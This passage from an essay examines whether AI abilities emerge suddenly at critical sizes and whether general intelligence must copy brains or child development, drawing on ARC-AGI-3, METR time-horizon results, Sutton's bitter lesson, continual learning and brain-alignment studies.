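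The apparent threshold also depends on the length of the task. To succeed half the time, a model needs an accuracy of about 96.6 percent per step on a 20-step task and 99.3 percent on a 100-step task. The critical point in this example is therefore a property of the test. In practice, though, success on the whole task may be what matters. A client wants a contract with no serious mistakes, and a program that gets 18 of 20 clauses right may be useless to her. Steady improvement could therefore make machines useful for a job quite suddenly.

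Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted how many digits were wrong, instead of requiring a perfect answer, the improvement looked gradual instead of sudden. When they used more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that over 92 percent of the sudden abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two marking schemes, neither of which gave partial credit.

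### Which jumps survive better measurement?

Berti and colleagues think this criticism goes too far. They point out that counting wrong digits is a strange way to measure arithmetic. A model that answers 2724 when the right answer is 9724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. They add that a few tasks, including translation from French to English, still showed sharp improvements when researchers gave partial credit. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

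Several experiments suggest that some jumps are real. Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. On some tests, the models scored no better than chance until their error at predicting text fell below a certain level, and then they began to improve. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* quotes their conclusion that continuous measures "cannot eliminate the observed tipping point". That tipping point is a level of prediction error rather than a critical size, because a smaller model can also reach it if it trains for long enough.

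Gu and colleagues found a threshold in the training data, according to Berti and colleagues. They mixed a small set of invented biographies into a large amount of web text. A model learned almost none of the biographies unless they exceeded a critical share of the data, even after training on each fact thousands of times. This happens because a model has limited capacity, which goes first to whatever reduces its errors most. This threshold in experience is genuine, and it remained when the researchers used a continuous measure, but it concerned how well a model memorised one kind of fact.

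Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found evidence that both sides could be partly right. They trained hundreds of small models at each size, with different random starting weights, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that had not, with few in between. The share that had learned the general method rose gradually as the models got larger.

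Suppose 30 percent of models succeed at one size and 60 percent at the next. A laboratory that trains one model at each size may see a failure followed by a success and conclude that it has found a critical size. Each model has either learned the method or not, but there is no size at which all models suddenly learn it. Zhao and colleagues confirmed that models still fell into these two groups when error was measured on a continuous scale.

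In one experiment, successful models appeared suddenly once the networks had three layers, and single-layer models never succeeded, however wide they were. A minimum depth makes sense for a particular method of calculation, since a network needs enough successive steps to carry it out. In a similar experiment with language models, the two groups differed mainly in whether they had relearned the useful but very narrow skill of answering multiple-choice questions in the required format.

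Sharp changes during training may be more common. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's writing, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time.

In the broadest comparison, Sun and Wang analysed 1,186 models on six tests and 4,569 models on six harder ones. Berti and colleagues report that none of the twelve tests showed a sharp transition with size. This is good evidence that there is no single size at which all language models suddenly improve. It is weaker evidence about any one design, because combining designs that jumped at different sizes would produce a smooth curve.

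### Which versions can be tested?

The claim that reaching a critical size is enough to produce general intelligence has been refuted. Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain did not develop it, and neither did elephants, which have more neurons than humans. Diesmann's remark that large networks do "qualitatively different things" does not change this, because his published work is about patterns of firing.

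A defender can reply that size produces intelligence only in a system with the right design and upbringing. Researchers could test this version by training one artificial network design at many closely spaced sizes, with several runs at each, and measuring how much practice each model needs to learn a wide range of unfamiliar tasks. They would give credit for partial progress. If there is a critical size, learning should improve sharply at about the same size on most tasks and in most runs. If abilities instead improve at scattered sizes, as they did in the list by Wei and colleagues, that design has no critical size within the range tested.

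The same experiment would test the effect of experience if the size were fixed and the amount of training varied. Results so far make it plausible that a learner passes many small thresholds, each for a particular skill or kind of fact. In none of them did a system that could learn only a few things become able, at a single point in its training, to learn almost anything.

Nobody can yet assess whether there is a threshold in biological detail, because we have no wiring diagram of a mammal's brain. Turing's version can't be assessed yet either, because we have no way to count ideas. Simon's prediction can't be tested as it stands because he doesn't say how many neurons general intelligence should require. If a simulation fails at any size, he can answer that it needs to be larger. A supporter could make the prediction testable by naming the design, the size, the training and the test before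 anyone builds the system.

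## Must a general intelligence resemble a brain or a child?

As of late 2026, the AI systems closest to general intelligence are language models, which neither simulate a brain nor develop like a child. If they or their successors become generally intelligent, neither approach will have been necessary.

### How far AI has come by other means

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A player has to discover what each action does, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9 percent with software that also kept its earlier reasoning and compressed long histories. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that an earlier OpenAI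 model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 percent in the notes-only setup, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 percent.

Under the second arrangement, Astra used fewer actions than a typical person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize set the human baseline by testing roughly 500 members of the public and taking the median among those who finished each level. It had wrongly expected people to stay more efficient even after AI could finish the games. But this comparison counts only experience inside the game, while Chollet's definition of intelligence would also count everything Astra learned in training.

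ARC Prize writes that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is far more open-ended. Mathematics benchmarks have a similar limitation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult problems assembled by the research group Epoch AI. A computer can check the answers, so the score is weak evidence of whether a model can choose a problem worth solving.

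METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, times skilled people on each task and fits a curve to the model's successes, which one can write as

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $p$ is the model's chance of success and $\beta$ sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon $h$ is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. Suppose $h$ is 40 hours and $\beta$ is 1. The model would then complete 80 percent of ten-hour tasks, but it would reach 99 percent only on tasks shorter than about 24 minutes.

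Until the autumn, METR considered any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable because it had too few long tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a press report that Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes much weaker results on work that needs judgment. The models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

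Ordinary research work also looks harder for AI than the benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents succeeded on 46 percent of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23 percent in March. A model that followed the curve above would complete 93 percent of three-hour tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such figures that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overestimate what AI can do at work. METR had warned that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, so the two sets of figures don't contradict each other. But the workplace figures are the better guide to whether a machine could take up an unfamiliar job.

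Astra is no longer the newest model. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking from late November, includes GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon. It ranks models by users' votes, which can't show whether the newer models have better judgment.

None of these results establishes general intelligence, but they cover a far wider range of tasks than any brain simulation or child machine has managed. The two routes are therefore no longer the only serious candidates, though they could still matter if brains and children have something that language models lack.

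### Aeroplanes and the bitter lesson

A machine may be able to think without neurons or a childhood, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig make this comparison in their standard AI textbook, noting that inventors succeeded once they stopped imitating birds and studied aerodynamics. It is a good reply to the view that a general intelligence must resemble a person.

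The history of flight also shows that borrowing from nature can help. Wilbur Wright watched how birds twist their wingtips to keep their balance, and the brothers built a wing that could twist. Later, engineers learned from aerodynamics which features of a bird produce lift and which they could leave out. Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence, so an engineer who leaves out some feature of the brain can't know in advance whether intelligence depends on it. Aeroplanes also lack some of birds' abilities, such as landing on a branch. That hardly matters for transport, but general intelligence requires a wide range of abilities, so a machine that lacked some human ones might not have it.

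Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argued more broadly in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that in seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computing had repeatedly beaten programs that relied on human knowledge. Many chess researchers tried to build in a master's understanding of the game, but the program that beat Kasparov relied on massive search. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton thought this happened because computing keeps getting cheaper. Built-in knowledge helps at first, but it tends to make a program more complicated and less able to use the extra computing.

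Sutton was criticising engineers who build their own ideas of how people think into their programs. His lesson counts heavily against Cyc's hand-written facts, and against Spaun, whose designers decided what each part would compute. It counts less against brain emulation, which would copy measured cells instead of a theory of thought. It somewhat supports the child machine, because Sutton wanted programs that make their own discoveries. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he criticised language models for imitating what people write instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions.

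Computing can replace human insight only where a machine has enough to learn from. A Go program can play millions of games against itself, and a language model can read much of the internet. But a robot learning to care for a frail patient can't practise by making a million mistakes. The case for copying people is strongest in tasks like this, where experience is scarce.

### Learning a new game

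In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake and three colleagues used the video game Frostbite to show how much faster people learn. The player jumps between ice floes to collect blocks for an igloo. DeepMind's game-playing network scored less than a tenth as much as a human player, although it had about 924 hours of play and the human had two hours of practice. A person can also switch at once to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, whereas the network would have needed retraining.

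Lake and his colleagues thought people learn quickly because they build models of what causes what, use an early understanding of objects and other minds, and combine old ideas into new ones. They left open whether children inherit these abilities or learn them.

Astra has overturned the comparison for at least one kind of game. It also seems to use something like the models that Lake's team had in mind. ARC Prize found that Astra's notes recorded objects, positions and rules in a shorthand it made up as it played. When it could run its own code in a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict where the patrols would go, then checked the predictions against what happened.

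Lake and his colleagues may well have been right about what fast learning requires. But Astra apparently acquired those abilities through general training on an enormous amount of data, and nobody had to build them in by copying a child. This doesn't settle how a machine could acquire them from as little experience as a child gets.

### The skills animals share

In 2023 Zador and a large group of neuroscientists and AI researchers argued that AI should first match the skills that people share with other animals. Perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and language came very late. In their view, a machine that could deal with the physical world as well as a mouse does would have most of what it needed for human intelligence. To measure progress, they proposed an "embodied Turing test", which checks whether a machine behaves like an animal.

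Robots have improved since then. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 percent success rate. That is useful work, but it is one task in a place that people have arranged to be predictable. If a household job took 20 steps and a robot had an independent 96 percent chance of succeeding at each, it would finish the job only $0.96^{20}$, or about 44 percent, of the time.

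The methods behind this progress draw little from developmental robotics. Dupoux and colleagues describe a growing class of robot controllers that start from networks trained on large collections of images and text, then learn to produce movements. These controllers have progressed further than robots that explored by curiosity. But robots still can't match a mouse in an unfamiliar field, even though language models have surpassed most people at examinations. Zador's group was therefore right that skill with words does not bring physical skill. Their stronger claim, that animal skills must come first, looks doubtful, since language models learned to write software without them.

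### Do deployed models learn?

Dupoux and colleagues argue that AI models learn "essentially nothing" once people start using them. A developer trains a model, freezes its weights and releases it. If the world changes, or a user's work differs from the training data, the model can't adjust its weights. More training data can't fully solve this, because the data always misses some rare cases and new ones keep appearing.

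Yet Astra plainly learns the rules of a game while playing it. A language model's output depends on its weights $\theta$ and on its context $c$, the text and images in front of it:

$$\text{output}=f_\theta(c)$$

During a game, $c$ grows and $\theta$ stays the same. Astra's discoveries are stored in its notes and history, so if someone deletes them, it has to start again. Keeping more of that history can help a lot. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, with the same weights, did three times as well when the software kept its earlier reasoning and compressed its context.

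Models can learn a surprising amount from material in their context. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model translated about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. This partly answers Dupoux and colleagues, who contrast the small adjustments current models make in use with a child's learning of a whole language. But a child learns without a grammar book and retains the language, while the model loses what it learned in context when the conversation ends.

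Saved notes can carry knowledge from one conversation to the next, but it is unclear whether they can replace changes in the weights. A new employee can write down where the files are kept much more easily than a feel for which of two promising ideas will work. METR compares its task times to those of a new hire or a freelancer, because real jobs draw on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge and familiarity with a project. A model that doesn't learn from its work has to rely on general knowledge and notes, as a well-read new hire would.

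Engineers could let the weights keep changing, but training a network on something new tends to overwrite what it knew before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind took a partial remedy from the brain, where some synapses become less changeable after learning. They trained a network on a new task while minimising

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2.$$

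Here $L_{\text{new}}$ is the error on the new task, $\theta_i^{*}$ is the value of a weight after the old task, and $F_i$ estimates how much the old task depends on that weight. The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method protects old skills. The larger $F_i$ is, the larger the penalty for changing the weight. The method slows forgetting, but each new task leaves fewer weights free to change, which limits how much the network can learn.

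Dupoux and colleagues also mention newer methods that adapt language models, speech recognisers and robots while they are in use, and call them "minor variations over an overall rigid system". That still seems a fair description of changes to the weights, but "essentially nothing" is too strong a description of how the whole system behaves.

### Copying a part, or arriving at the same place

An engineer can borrow one idea from the brain, as Kirkpatrick's team did, and ignore the rest. Sometimes engineers and evolution reach the same solution separately. In 1988 Sutton published a learning method that uses the difference between the reward a learner expected and the reward it now expects to get:

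$$\delta = r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $V(s)$ is the expected future reward before a step and $V(s')$ the expected future reward after it. As before, $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like $\delta$. They fire when juice arrives unexpectedly. Once the monkey has learned that a light predicts the juice, they fire at the light instead, and they fall quiet if the juice fails to come. Psychologists' theories of animal learning had influenced Sutton, but he had not copied these neurons.

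Language models may have converged on the brain in a similar way. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with brain recordings from people reading or listening to language. They gave the models the same text and used part of the data to fit a simple formula that turns a model's internal activity into a predicted brain response. They then tested the formula on sentences that had not been used to fit it. On some recordings, the best models predicted nearly all the variation that was not noise. Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues later found that a model trained on 100 million words, about as many as a child might hear, predicted brain responses almost as well as models trained on far more.

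Part of the match between language models and brain scans may come from how researchers test it. Scans taken close together tend to look alike, so if neighbouring sentences from one passage end up in both the fitting data and the test data, a program can predict the test scans well from timing alone. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues showed that a crude timing signal predicted a widely used set of scans better than the language models did. When they kept each passage entirely in either the fitting data or the test data, the length and position of a sentence and the meanings of its individual words accounted for most of the models' remaining success.

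A successful formula shows that the model contains information related to the brain's response, but the two could still process that information differently. The recordings also come mostly from areas that handle language. People with severe damage to those areas can often still do arithmetic or play chess, so even a perfect match there would not show how a brain reasons.

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues described a structure in language models that resembles a global workspace. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and that a few pieces of information at a time enter a shared workspace, which broadcasts them to all the processes. Such a structure would help to explain how a system combines separate skills, something the models trained on children's data could not do.

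The resemblance to Baars's theory calls for caution, because the layers of a language model already read from and write to a shared list of numbers, so some broadcasting comes with the design. The resemblance is closer if only a small part of that information is widely available and blocking that part disrupts many different tasks but spares automatic ones. Even then, it would be evidence that training can produce a brain-like arrangement without anyone copying a brain. This would support the view that brains contain useful solutions but weaken the claim that engineers have to get them from neuroscience.

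### The Thousand Brains Project

The Thousand Brains Project borrows much more from the brain. It grew out of Numenta, the company of inventor and neuroscience writer Jeff Hawkins, and builds on his theory that the cortex consists of many similar columns that each learn models of whole objects. Its software, Monty, copies what Hawkins thinks a column does but has no spiking neurons.

One of Monty's sensors sees or touches only a small patch of an object, such as part of a mug's rim. A learning module records the patch's shape, colour and position on the object. The sensor then moves, and the module adds another patch to a three-dimensional map. To recognise an object, the module starts with many guesses about which object it is, which way it is turned and where the sensor is on it. After each movement, the module uses each guess to predict what the sensor should find next, and gives more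 weight to the guesses that predict well. Several modules can also compare their guesses and vote.

Niels Leadholm, Viviane Clay and colleagues tested Monty in 2025 on 77 simulated household objects, each of which it had learned from 14 orientations. It could usually identify an object and its orientation, even with noisy sensors and unfamiliar orientations. Voting let it reach an answer in fewer steps. When it learned the objects one after another, it kept what it had learned about earlier ones, while a standard vision network forgot them. It also needed far less computation to learn.

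Those are real strengths in areas where current AI is weak. But Monty avoids forgetting largely because it stores a separate map for each object, so new maps don't overwrite old ones. Overlapping knowledge, such as law or grammar, is harder to store separately. The test also involved single, rigid objects, and Monty does not reason or use language. Sutton's lesson gives some reason to doubt that its built-in maps will remain an advantage as the tasks get broader. To answer that doubt, the project would have to show the same fast learning on many more kinds of task.

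### Data and electricity

A large language model is trained on thousands of times more words than a child hears. Developers can pay for the computing to use that much text where it exists, but not enough exists about a newly invented machine or a disease with thirty known patients. A learning rule taken from the brain, or a better understanding of how toddlers choose what to learn from, could be most valuable in such cases. So far there is little evidence that either would help, and the best BabyLM entries made little use of the way children learn.

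The brain's other obvious advantage is that it runs on about 20 watts. ARC Prize calculates that at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a 90-minute session would cost

$$0.020\text{ kW}\times1.5\text{ h}\times\$0.20=\$0.006.$$

Astra's best score cost $18,817 for a full set of games. The two sums aren't directly comparable, because the price of using Astra covers much more than electricity and the test includes more games than one person plays in a session, but the gap is still very large.

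Emulating a brain on ordinary computers would not close the energy gap between computers and brains. Holding a human-sized brain model in memory would take at least 4,500 Blackwell Ultra processors. At about 1.4 kilowatts each, they could draw 6.3 megawatts, more than 300,000 times as much as the brain they were copying.

Chips that work more like neurons are more energy-efficient. Intel's Hala Point, a research computer from 2024, can simulate up to 1.15 billion simple neurons and draws at most 2.6 kilowatts. Seventy-five of them would have about as many neurons as a human brain and would draw up to 195 kilowatts, nearly 10,000 times as much as the brain. They would also have only about 110 synapses per neuron, compared with at least a thousand in the brain. An engineer who wanted to match the brain's low power use would therefore have to copy some of its physical workings, but could try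 to do so without mapping anyone's neural connections.
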